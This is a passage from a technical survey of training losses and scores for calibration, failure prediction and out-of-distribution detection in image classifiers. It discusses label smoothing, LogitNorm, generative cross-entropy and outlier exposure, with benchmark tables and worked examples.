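Suppose a ten-class network has a confidence of 0.95 on two images, but the true chance of being right is 0.99 for one and 0.50 for the other. With α = 0.1, the extra downward push on the top logit is 0.089 for the first image and 0.040 for the second, so this push lowers confidence more for the more reliable prediction.

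Real training uses one label per image instead of true probabilities. The same formula then gives a downward push of 0.09 when the predicted class matches the label and an upward push of 0.01 when it does not. Xia and colleagues reach similar conclusions from this version, which applies most directly when training leaves some images misclassified, as is common on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network usually classifies nearly every training image correctly by the end of training, so the uneven push must cause harm earlier or through a mechanism that the formula does not describe.

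Xia and colleagues compared test images with the same MSP and found that wrong predictions had higher top logits than correct ones after label smoothing, but similar top logits after NLL training. This difference explains why post-hoc logit normalisation repairs much of the damage in label-smoothed networks but does little for those trained with NLL.

The main experiments varied only α, using a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet and a segmentation network on Cityscapes street scenes. They excluded mixup and similar methods, which also alter the labels. Label smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the network answered every input, but increased it when the network could reject doubtful ones, and a larger α made this worse. When the permitted error rate on ImageNet was 1%, the label-smoothed networks could classify almost no images. In one street scene, both the label-smoothed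 network and the ordinary one mistook part of a pavement for road, but the label-smoothed network was much more confident.

Xia and colleagues also combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and kept the 10% of images with the highest confidence.

| Training | Photographs kept | Sketches kept | Wrong predictions among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 7,940 | 1,148 | 1.8% |
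| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 1,666 | 5.2% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 6,808 | 2,280 | 8.5% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 2,362 | 10.0% |

The strongest smoothing doubled the number of sketches among the most confident images. Confidence therefore became worse at separating familiar-looking images from unfamiliar ones, as well as correct predictions from wrong ones. However, the sketches show ImageNet's classes, so they are not out-of-distribution under the label-based rule.

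Label smoothing may also explain why Cattelan and Silva found accurate ImageNet networks that rank their errors poorly. Xia and colleagues report that many such networks were trained with label smoothing, using recipes that developers had tuned for accuracy. Label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some researchers use it without mentioning it in their papers.

### Wrong predictions and unknown classes

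A detector should reject a misclassified in-distribution image in failure prediction but accept it in OOD detection, so a training loss can improve results on one task and worsen them on the other.

Zhu and colleagues derive the best possible rule for each task. Failure prediction should reject an input when the true probability of its most likely class is too low, and OOD detection should reject it when the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density is too low. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and two equally common ID classes follow normal distributions centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1. At 0, both classes are equally likely, so a classifier will be wrong half the time and failure prediction should reject the input. At 8, the true probability of the class centred at 2 is almost exactly 1, so failure prediction should accept the input. An OOD detector should probably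 reject it, because it lies six standard deviations from that class's centre.

MSP works as a baseline for both tasks because both rules flag inputs that fall between classes. Only the OOD rule flags inputs beyond the outer edge of a class, and better class probabilities cannot help detect them.

Two training methods that do improve failure prediction provide a practical test. The first, Moon and colleagues' correctness ranking loss (CRL), tracks how often the network classifies each image correctly during training. It penalizes the network for being more confident about an image with a worse record than about one with a better record.

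The other method, Zhu and colleagues' own, looks for flat minima, which are weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They reasoned that a prediction that stays correct under such changes must have a comfortable margin over the other classes. They had also noticed that, late in ordinary training, failure prediction got worse while accuracy kept rising, and hoped that flatter minima would prevent that decline.

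One method combines two existing techniques, sharpness-aware minimization and stochastic weight averaging. Sharpness-aware minimization moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from many later points in training. On CIFAR-10, the combination raised a ResNet110's failure-prediction AUROC from 0.901 to 0.941 and cut its ECE from 0.038 to 0.005, with almost no change in accuracy.

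On CIFAR-100, both methods improved calibration and failure prediction for every network. The last column of the table shows the AUROC of MSP for detecting OOD images, averaged over six datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes.

| Network | Training | ECE | AUROC, failure prediction | AUROC, OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | NLL | 0.150 | 0.849 | 0.742 |
| ResNet110 | CRL | 0.101 | 0.866 | 0.727 |
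| ResNet110 | Flat minima | 0.023 | 0.874 | 0.729 |
| Wide ResNet | NLL | 0.071 | 0.885 | 0.780 |
| Wide ResNet | CRL | 0.035 | 0.890 | 0.768 |
| Wide ResNet | Flat minima | 0.058 | 0.899 | 0.815 |
| DenseNet | NLL | 0.080 | 0.862 | 0.768 |
| DenseNet | CRL | 0.048 | 0.870 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet | Flat minima | 0.021 | 0.878 | 0.713 |

OOD detection got worse in five of the six comparisons with NLL, although some of the drops are small. The exception is the Wide ResNet trained for flat minima, whose calibration improved the least. The DenseNet's AUROC dropped by 0.055 while its ECE fell by almost three-quarters. These results strongly suggest that calibration is not the main limit on MSP as a detector.

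On CIFAR-10, by contrast, both methods improved OOD detection for all three networks, and flat minima raised the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.040. The data therefore show only that better calibration can accompany either better or worse detection, not that it harms detection.

After flat-minima training on CIFAR-100, replacing MSP with the energy score raised the OOD AUROC to 0.802 for the ResNet110, 0.885 for the Wide ResNet and 0.798 for the DenseNet. The first two are well above the energy score's AUROC after ordinary training. For the ResNet110 at least, flat minima seem to have made the logits more informative about OOD inputs, in a way that MSP does not capture.

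### Losses that remove the reward for large logits

LogitNorm, the loss of Wei and colleagues, divides the logits by their own norm before applying the softmax:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\|z\|)}}$$

The constant τ sets the norm of the rescaled logits. At the CIFAR-10 default of τ = 0.04, the norm is 25 for every training image. Doubling all the original logits leaves the loss unchanged, so the network can reduce it only by changing their direction. A large τ limits how far the loss can fall. With ten classes and τ = 1, it cannot fall below 0.797.

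At test time, Wei and colleagues calculate MSP from the original logits, without dividing by the norm. The loss never rewarded these logits for being large, and their norm turns out to be informative. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average norms were:

| Loss | Norm, CIFAR-10 | Norm, house numbers | Mean FPR95, six OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| NLL with a penalty on the norm | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
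| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

Small logits alone do not improve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A direct penalty on the logit norm made the logits small for both in-distribution (ID) and OOD images, and detection was worse than with ordinary training. With LogitNorm, by contrast, the average norm was three times as large for ID images as for OOD images of house numbers.

On house numbers, LogitNorm reduced FPR95 from 50.3% to 8.0% and raised AUROC from 0.935 to 0.985. Accuracy stayed close to 94.7%. The gains were smaller with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, where the mean FPR95 over the six OOD datasets fell from 79.8% to 58.5%. On Places365 scenes, where input-dependent temperatures had also failed, FPR95 fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%.

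These better detectors have some of the worst raw calibration of any networks in this literature. LogitNorm raised the ECE from 0.032 to 0.670 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.117 to 0.705 on CIFAR-100 because it keeps the logits small. With ten classes and a logit norm of 1.48, the MSP cannot exceed 0.35, yet the network is right about 95% of the time. The network is therefore extremely underconfident, and its softmax behaves much like ODIN's at a high temperature.

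Scaling with a fitted temperature removes nearly all of this error. After scaling, the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.004 with LogitNorm and 0.007 with NLL. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.017 with LogitNorm and 0.022 with NLL. LogitNorm therefore gives good detection before scaling and good calibration after it. Choosing between these networks as detectors by their raw ECE would be very misleading.

Zhu and colleagues retrained their networks with LogitNorm and ran both tests. The table gives AUROCs.

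| ID dataset and network | Failure prediction, NLL | Failure prediction, LogitNorm | OOD detection, NLL | OOD detection, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.901 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.923 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.931 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.849 | 0.796 | 0.742 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.885 | 0.822 | 0.780 | 0.866 |
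| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.862 | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.821 |

OOD detection improved and failure prediction got worse in all six cases. One likely reason failure prediction got worse is that LogitNorm removes a useful incentive along with the harmful one. A network trained with NLL can reduce its loss on a misclassified training image by shrinking the logits, so their size comes to reflect uncertainty between known classes. Shrinking the logits has no effect on the LogitNorm loss.

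IsoMax, an entropic loss that Macêdo and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates training confidence from test confidence more explicitly. The network learns a prototype, a typical point in feature space, for each class. The logit of class $k$ is minus the distance $d_k$ from the input's features to that prototype, multiplied during training by a constant $E$:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{-E\,d_y}}{\sum_k e^{-E\,d_k}}$$

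E is typically 10 during training, which lets the network reach a low loss with only modest differences between the distances. At test time, E is set to 1, and the entropy of the resulting probabilities is the OOD score. For an image at distances of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.8 from three prototypes, the entropy is 0.0005 nats with E = 10 and 0.935 nats with E = 1.

The high entropy at test time keeps most scores from crowding near zero, which leaves room for OOD inputs to differ from ID ones. But the network can still be miscalibrated. The image above gets a confidence of 0.61 even if the network is right on nearly all such images, so its outputs need a fitted temperature before they can be read as probabilities.

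### Generative cross-entropy

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, change the loss in a different way. Ordinary cross-entropy maximizes the probability of the label given the image. They instead aim to maximize the probability of the image given its label. By Bayes' theorem, this is proportional to the network's probability for the label divided by the average probability it gives that label over all images. They estimate the average from the current batch of $B$ training images:

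$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} p(y_i \mid x_j)}$$

If a batch contains two cats and two other animals, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on each cat and 0.1 on each other animal, the ratio for a cat is 0.9/2.0 and its loss is 0.80. If the probability of "cat" on each other animal is 0.6 instead, the ratio is 0.9/3.0 and the loss rises to 1.20. The NLL for each cat is 0.105 in both cases. Raising the probability of "cat" by the same factor on every image therefore does not reduce the loss.

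Unlike label smoothing, this loss sets no finite target for the logits. In the batch above, the loss on a cat approaches its minimum of log 2 only as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Zhan and colleagues prove that the loss is strictly proper under a mild condition on the data, so with unlimited data it would recover the true probabilities. Ordinary cross-entropy has the same guarantee, so any advantage must come from training on limited data.

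They therefore trained networks on small subsets of the usual datasets and compared six losses. The generalized cross-entropy in the table is an older loss that lies between NLL and the absolute error. The ECE figures are for a ResNet-50 trained on 5,000 or 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The AUROCs are for OOD detection using entropy, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Loss | ECE, 5,000 images | ECE, 2,000 images | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (near) | AUROC, house numbers (far) |
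|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative cross-entropy | 0.068 | 0.106 | 0.872 | 0.949 |
| NLL | 0.078 | 0.148 | 0.862 | 0.884 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.866 | 0.904 |
| Focal loss | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| Absolute error | 0.092 | 0.160 | 0.862 | 0.916 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.144 | 0.868 | 0.938 |

Generative cross-entropy raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.884 to 0.949 and had a lower ECE than NLL. The other losses show that these two improvements need not go together. Focal loss had the lowest ECE with 5,000 images but also the lowest far-OOD AUROC. Generalized cross-entropy and the absolute error were worse calibrated than NLL but better at detecting house numbers.

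Generative cross-entropy's advantage over NLL is larger than its advantage over simpler alternatives. Training on the Brier score reached 0.938, which is 0.010 below generative cross-entropy and within its standard deviation of 0.013 over five runs. NLL was especially unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.034, because some runs gave very high confidence to images of house numbers. The near-OOD gain over NLL was only 0.010. All the losses were combined with mixup and a related method that pastes pieces of images together, so the comparison does not show how any of them performs alone.

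The loss can improve detection only through the features and logits that the network learns from ID images, because the training batches contain no OOD images and the network scores each test image without reference to a batch. Zhan and colleagues instead suggest that the loss helps because the network can seldom be confident about an unfamiliar image relative to the rest of its batch. Higher accuracy may explain part of any benefit, since the loss raised accuracy from 84.1% to 85.2% with 5,000 training images and from 72.5% to 76.6% with 2,000.

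### Doubts about auxiliary losses

Some methods add further terms to cross-entropy. *VOLTA* (2026), whose subtitle refers to the "surprising ineffectiveness" of auxiliary losses, removes four of them from a more complicated method. One enforced a margin between classes, one required the network to reconstruct its input, one encouraged diversity, and one was contrastive. The simplified method compares an input's features with a learned prototype for each class. It trains on cross-entropy alone, with a learned temperature, and a second temperature is fitted after training.

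This simplified method had an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, the lowest in its comparison, which shows that good calibration does not require auxiliary losses. The result is weaker evidence that those losses are ineffective, because the simplified method used features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, while most of the other methods used a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The experiment meant to isolate each component also uses the simplified method as its "full" model. Since that model has no reconstruction loss, the experiment cannot show what such a loss contributes.

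Taylor-Sensus, one of the competing methods, also uses an auxiliary loss, adding 0.1 times the variance of the logits to the cross-entropy. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, its AUROC was 0.724 and its ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.687 and 0.017 for the simplified method. The method with the lower calibration error was again the weaker detector, but the networks differ too much to attribute the better detection to the variance penalty.

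## Training on outlier examples to raise entropy

Losses that use only ID data affect the network's outputs on unfamiliar images indirectly. A more direct approach is to collect images from outside the known classes, called outliers, and train the network to give them high entropy. But nobody can collect examples of every kind of image a deployed system might receive.

### The outlier loss

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, add a second term to the usual loss:

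$$L = \mathbb{E}_\text{in}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\text{out}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x))\bigr]$$

The distribution $U$ gives each class a probability of 1/K, and the constant β sets the weight of the outliers. The KL divergence is zero only when the output is uniform, which is also where entropy reaches its maximum, log K.

Suppose the network with the classes cat, dog and horse assigns the logits 4, 2 and 1 to an outlier photograph of a tractor. The KL term is then 0.738. Its slope with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, or 0.510 for cat, −0.219 for dog and −0.291 for horse. A training step therefore lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. When the logits reach 3, 2.5 and 2, the term has fallen to 0.082.

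Where outliers resemble ID images, the two terms conflict. Let $f_\text{in}$ and $f_\text{out}$ be the densities of ID images and training outliers at an input $x$, and let $q_k$ be the true class probabilities for an ID image there. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when

$$p_k(x) = \frac{f_\text{in}(x)\,q_k + \beta f_\text{out}(x)/K}{f_\text{in}(x) + \beta f_\text{out}(x)}$$

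This is a weighted average of the true probabilities and the uniform distribution. The table shows the result for a ten-class network with β = 0.5, for inputs that would certainly belong to one class if they were ID.

| Outlier density ÷ ID density | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.271 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1.270 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 2.210 |

For images with one clear class, entropy now rises with the ratio of outlier density to ID density, which is what the best possible detector would use. Ordinary NLL training does not reward the network for representing that ratio. The formula holds only where there are ID images or training outliers. Where both densities are zero, the output does not affect the loss and could be anything.

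### Which outliers to use

Lee and colleagues tested the loss on VGG networks with MSP as the score. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that the detector caught while accepting 95% of ID images (100% minus FPR95). In the fourth column, the outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs for the house-number network and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 network. In the last column, the outliers came from an image generator.

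| ID data | OOD images | No outliers | Outliers from the other dataset | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% | 90.1% |
| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| House numbers | LSUN scenes | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 13.7% | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

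The house-number network, trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, detected every LSUN scene, although it had seen none in training. The CIFAR-10 network, trained with house numbers as outliers, learned to detect nearly all house numbers but detected fewer scenes than before. This is probably because the CIFAR-10 photographs were more varied. They have little in common except that they are not close-ups of digits, and a rule that covers them also covers scenes. House numbers all look alike, so the CIFAR-10 network could satisfy the outlier term in its loss by recognizing digits, without changing its response to other inputs. Near-perfect detection of the training outliers therefore does not show that a network will detect other OOD inputs.

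The position of the outliers matters too. In a two-dimensional example, Lee and colleagues scattered 100 outliers over a square of side 100 that contained two small classes, and the network stayed overconfident around the classes. When they instead scattered 100 outliers over a square of side 40, about six times as densely, the network was confident only on the classes themselves, and its confidence stayed low out to the edge of the larger square.

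To produce nearby outliers for images, they adapted a generative adversarial network (GAN). A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. An ordinary generator learns to imitate the training images. Theirs minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(G(z)))\bigr]$$

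The discriminator term keeps the generated images close to the ID data. The KL term is low where the classifier's output is nearly uniform, so it keeps the images away from the middle of any class. Images at the edges of the classes satisfy both terms.

The three networks train in a loop. The discriminator takes a step towards separating real images from generated ones, and the generator takes a step that lowers the loss above. The classifier then trains on labelled images and newly generated outliers. Convergence is not guaranteed, because the discriminator's step raises the objective, although the paper says that every step lowers it and that the loop must therefore converge.

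Training with the generator raised the CIFAR-10 network's detection rate for LSUN scenes to only 39.1%. Lee and colleagues tuned β, the batch size and the learning rate on 1,000 images from each OOD test dataset, so even these results relied on some knowledge of the test data.

A simpler way to use outliers is to give them their own class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, treats this method as a rough upper bound on detection performance when the OOD distribution is known in advance. The method generalizes poorly when the distribution is unknown. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with an eleventh class for house numbers detected 99.6% of house numbers but 0.0% of Tiny ImageNet images, scenes and noise.

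### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced generated outliers with a large and varied collection of real images. Their loss is the same apart from a constant, with a weight of 0.5 on the outliers. They usually used it to fine-tune an already trained network for ten epochs. For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and for larger images, from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. They chose the weight using noise and distorted ID images, so they did not use the test datasets for tuning.

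The table gives AUROCs for MSP, first averaged over all OOD datasets and then for the dataset most similar to the ID data.

| ID data | Mean, before | Mean, after | Most similar OOD data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 | Other ImageNet classes | 0.728 | 0.979 |
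| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 | 0.631 |

The average gains are far larger than those from any temperature fitted on ID data, but two of the four classifiers hardly improved on the OOD data most similar to their ID data. The Tiny ImageNet classifier did much better, perhaps because its outliers and its test images both came from the wider ImageNet collection.

Hendrycks and colleagues also retested the GAN method with its default settings and a single network for all OOD datasets. On CIFAR-10, the generated outliers raised the AUROC from 0.881 to only 0.896, while fine-tuning the same network on real outliers raised it to 0.972. Adding noise to ID images did not produce useful outliers, because the network quickly memorized the noise pattern.

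The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes averaged 78.5% on another detection metric, the area under the precision-recall curve. Thirty classes gave 85.1%, and fifty gave 85.3%. Using only 50,000 of the 80 million images made almost no difference.

After this training, the outlier term, KL(U‖p), is a better score than MSP. Scoring inputs by this measure of how far their output is from uniform raised the mean AUROC from 0.922 to 0.955 on Tiny ImageNet. Entropy is closely related, since it depends on the same divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖U). KL(U‖p) gives every class equal weight, so a few probabilities very close to zero can dominate it.

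Outlier exposure also improved calibration on a mixture of ID and OOD images. Hendrycks and colleagues counted every prediction on an OOD image as wrong and fitted a temperature on ID data for models trained with and without exposure. Exposure reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.126 to 0.056 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.113 to 0.065 on CIFAR-100.

They describe the mixture as half ID and half OOD, but these figures are hard to reconcile with that ratio. If confidence matches accuracy on ID images, the gap on such a mixture is at least half the average OOD confidence. A gap of 0.126 would then require an average OOD confidence of at most about 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues averaged 0.76 to 0.80 on other photographs. The figures would fit much better with the ratio used in the detection tests, which is one OOD image for every five ID images.

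On ID images alone, the effect on calibration is smaller. Training on generated outliers lowered the ECE of Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 0.185 to 0.146. Temperature scaling alone lowered it to 0.071, and the two together lowered it to 0.062. Temperature scaling therefore accounted for most of the improvement in ID calibration, although it would have done little for detection.

### Targets that are not uniform

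A uniform target treats a school bus as equally unlike a truck and a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that this discards useful information about which known classes an outlier resembles. Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure, replaces the uniform target with a flattened version of the network's own output:

$$q_T = \text{softmax}(z/T), \qquad T > 1$$

For an outlier with logits 4, 2 and 1, a temperature of T = 2 gives target probabilities of 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. If the target is treated as fixed, the gradient that lowers the top logit has magnitude 0.215, compared with 0.510 under the uniform target.

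The network learns T during training by minimizing the difference between $q_T$ and the uniform distribution plus the difference between $p$ and $q_T$. The first term pushes T higher, and the second pushes it toward 1. In a run on CIFAR-100, T settled between 1.5 and 2, then declined late in training. T is not used after training, so the method adds no overhead at test time.

The target is always flatter than the current output, so enough training on the outlier term alone would still make the output uniform. AOE mainly slows the flattening. Wan and colleagues prove that each AOE step shrinks the gap between the top two logits by less than a step towards the uniform target would. Their argument that this improves detection is weaker, because it relies on raising an upper bound on the difference between average ID and OOD confidence, which need not raise the difference itself. Even a larger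 difference would not guarantee a higher AUROC.

The evidence for AOE therefore comes from its experiments. Wan and colleagues trained ResNet-18s under the benchmark rules of Zhang and colleagues and used MSP as the score. The table gives AUROCs. For AOE, T and the network were trained together.

| ID data and OOD group | No outliers | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.956 |
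| CIFAR-10, far | 0.907 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.833 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.901 | 0.882 | 0.892 |

On far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200, both methods had a lower AUROC than a network trained without outliers. LogitNorm, which uses only ID data, reached 0.933. The training outliers were photographs from the other 800 ImageNet classes, so the network may have learned little from them about textures or the other far-OOD images.

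AOE's largest gain over ordinary outlier exposure, on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, may have little to do with how outliers resemble known classes. Giving each outlier a random class label produced an AUROC of 0.836, and random soft labels produced 0.841, compared with 0.814 for the uniform target used in ordinary outlier exposure. A random label, redrawn each time, gives the same average gradient as a uniform target, so the difference between those two scores could be mostly variation between runs, which had standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.02. With a Wide ResNet instead of a ResNet-18, AOE's gain on the same test was only 0.008.

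Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their targets become close to uniform when the outliers are very different from all the known classes. Their experiments measure detection and accuracy but do not test whether "recalibrating" the outlier labels improves ECE.

### The cost in accuracy

Outlier training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary test images only slightly. Wan and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on ImageNet-200, and that AOE restored the lost accuracy on ImageNet-200. When Hendrycks and colleagues used outliers from the start of training, the CIFAR-10 error rate fell from 5.16% to 4.26%. The choice of training procedure can have a larger effect. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports accuracies from 69.9% to 73.9% for three ways of training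 on CIFAR-100 with outlier exposure.

Outlier exposure lowers accuracy much more when known classes look unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from 597 classes of ImageNet photographs. They then tested accuracy on STL-10 and CINIC-10, which contain similar classes in photographs from other sources, and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these datasets. It improved detection of new classes on most OOD datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers.

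Minimizing the loss does not require these mistakes, because mixing the uniform distribution into the ideal output lowers the top probability but leaves the same class on top. However, the formula for the ideal output applies only to images that resemble the ID data or the outliers, and a corrupted photograph of a truck may resemble neither. If the network has learned to flatten its output for anything unusual, the logits for such an image will be close together, and a small error can change the predicted class.

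The source of the outliers may also have reduced accuracy. Many STL-10 and CINIC-10 images come from ImageNet, as the outliers did, so the network could have learned to treat images that look like ImageNet photographs as outliers. This cannot explain the lower accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Whatever the cause, a system trained this way detects outliers better but mislabels more known objects when it sees them in bad weather or through a different camera.

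### Whether this is still calibration

The usual definition of calibration does not cover OOD inputs, because they have no correct label, as when a classifier for cats, dogs and horses is given an X-ray. Extending calibration to OOD inputs requires a convention, and the natural conventions conflict with each other.

If every prediction on an OOD input counts as wrong, the ideal confidence is zero. A softmax cannot express that, because its top probability is never below 1/K. Even a ten-class network that gives a uniform output to every OOD input remains overconfident by 0.1. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by rescaling the confidence $c$ after the softmax:

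$$c' = \frac{c - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

This rescaling maps a uniform output to zero, and it lowered the calibration error on the mixtures. It also introduces a small error on familiar images by changing a correct ID confidence of 0.9 to 0.889.

If instead each OOD input has a label drawn at random from the known classes, the uniform output is correct. The outlier loss implicitly uses this convention. Its ideal output is calibrated on a mixture of β randomly labeled outliers per ID image. On ID images alone, that output is underconfident wherever outliers overlap with them. In the earlier example, at equal densities, the network's confidence would be 0.70 on images that it always classifies correctly.

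Both conventions make calibration depend on the proportion of inputs that are OOD. Suppose a network is right on 90% of the ID inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. If one in six inputs at that confidence is OOD and counts as wrong, accuracy falls to 75%. If half are OOD, it falls to 45%, even though the network is the same. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, which makes it a more suitable measure of what outlier training achieves.

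Images of known classes from a new source don't have this problem, because they have correct labels. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested whether outliers can improve calibration on such images without retraining. Their eight tasks included classifying mammograms from different scanners and wildlife photographs from different places. They fitted a temperature or another post-hoc correction on the ID calibration set plus pictures of textures equal to about 10% of its size.

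The textures were unrelated to the tasks, yet they consistently improved calibration on the shifted images, though on several datasets they worsened it on ordinary ID images. A temperature fitted this way avoids the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues measured, but it cannot give the network new features for recognizing outliers. The calibration benefit also disappeared when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three networks. Adding textures then often worsened calibration on the shifted images, and worsened it even more on the ID images.

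## What calibrated entropy cannot detect

Suppose training and recalibration worked perfectly, so that a network gave every ID input the true probability of each known class. This condition is stronger than calibration because it also removes the grouping loss. Entropy would then measure exactly how ambiguous an ID input is among the known classes. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog would still have high entropy, and an X-ray could still have entropy near zero.

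### Likely errors and unlikely inputs

The optimal rules for failure prediction and OOD detection, given earlier in words, both follow from a comparison of costs. For failure prediction, let a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection cost $c$, a number between 0 and 1. If the most likely class has a true probability of 0.8, accepting the input costs 0.2 on average. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when

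$$\max_k q_k(x) \ge 1 - c$$

This is known as Chow's rule. For OOD detection, Zhu and colleagues let π be the share of inputs that are ID and count both kinds of mistake equally. Accepting is then the better choice when

$$\frac{f_\text{in}(x)}{f_\text{out}(x)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The OOD rule does not use the class probabilities $q_k$, so making them more accurate can bring a detector closer to that rule only by accident.

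The earlier example of two normal classes, centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose the OOD inputs are uniformly distributed between −8 and 8, half of all inputs are OOD, and each rejection incurs a loss of 0.1. For an in-distribution input $x$, the true probability of the class centred at 2 is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$.

| Input | Top probability | Entropy | ID density ÷ OOD density | Likely error? | OOD? |
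|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.86 | reject | reject |
| 0.45 | 0.858 | 0.408 | 1.12 | reject | accept |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 3.19 | accept | accept |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.04 | accept | reject |

Chow's rule rejects inputs between −0.55 and 0.55. The OOD rule rejects those between −0.33 and 0.33 and those beyond 3.52 on either side. Entropy is a misleading OOD score in those outer regions, since it is lower at 5 than at the centre of the class.

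The AUROC of entropy in this example is 0.25, worse than chance, although every class probability is exactly right. Entropy falls steadily with distance from zero, so an OOD input gets the higher score only if it lies closer to zero than the ID input. Ranking by the density ratio would give an AUROC of about 0.81. If the OOD inputs instead cluster between the classes, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same classifier's entropy has an AUROC of 0.95, with no change in its calibration.

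Knowing the ID density perfectly would not be enough either. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD inputs with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that flags inputs with a low ID density has an AUROC of 0.855. It wrongly flags values around −3, although OOD inputs almost never fall there. Flagging high values instead gives an AUROC of 0.921. A density model with its mean far below zero would produce this better ranking, even though it would describe the ID data very badly.

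Conversely, scores designed for OOD detection tend to rank errors poorly. Zhu and colleagues tested several of these scores on failure prediction, and the table gives the AUROCs for a ResNet110. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score.

| Score or training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| MSP after outlier exposure | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| Largest logit | 0.850 | 0.777 |
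| Energy score | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| ReAct | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| ODIN | 0.795 | 0.690 |

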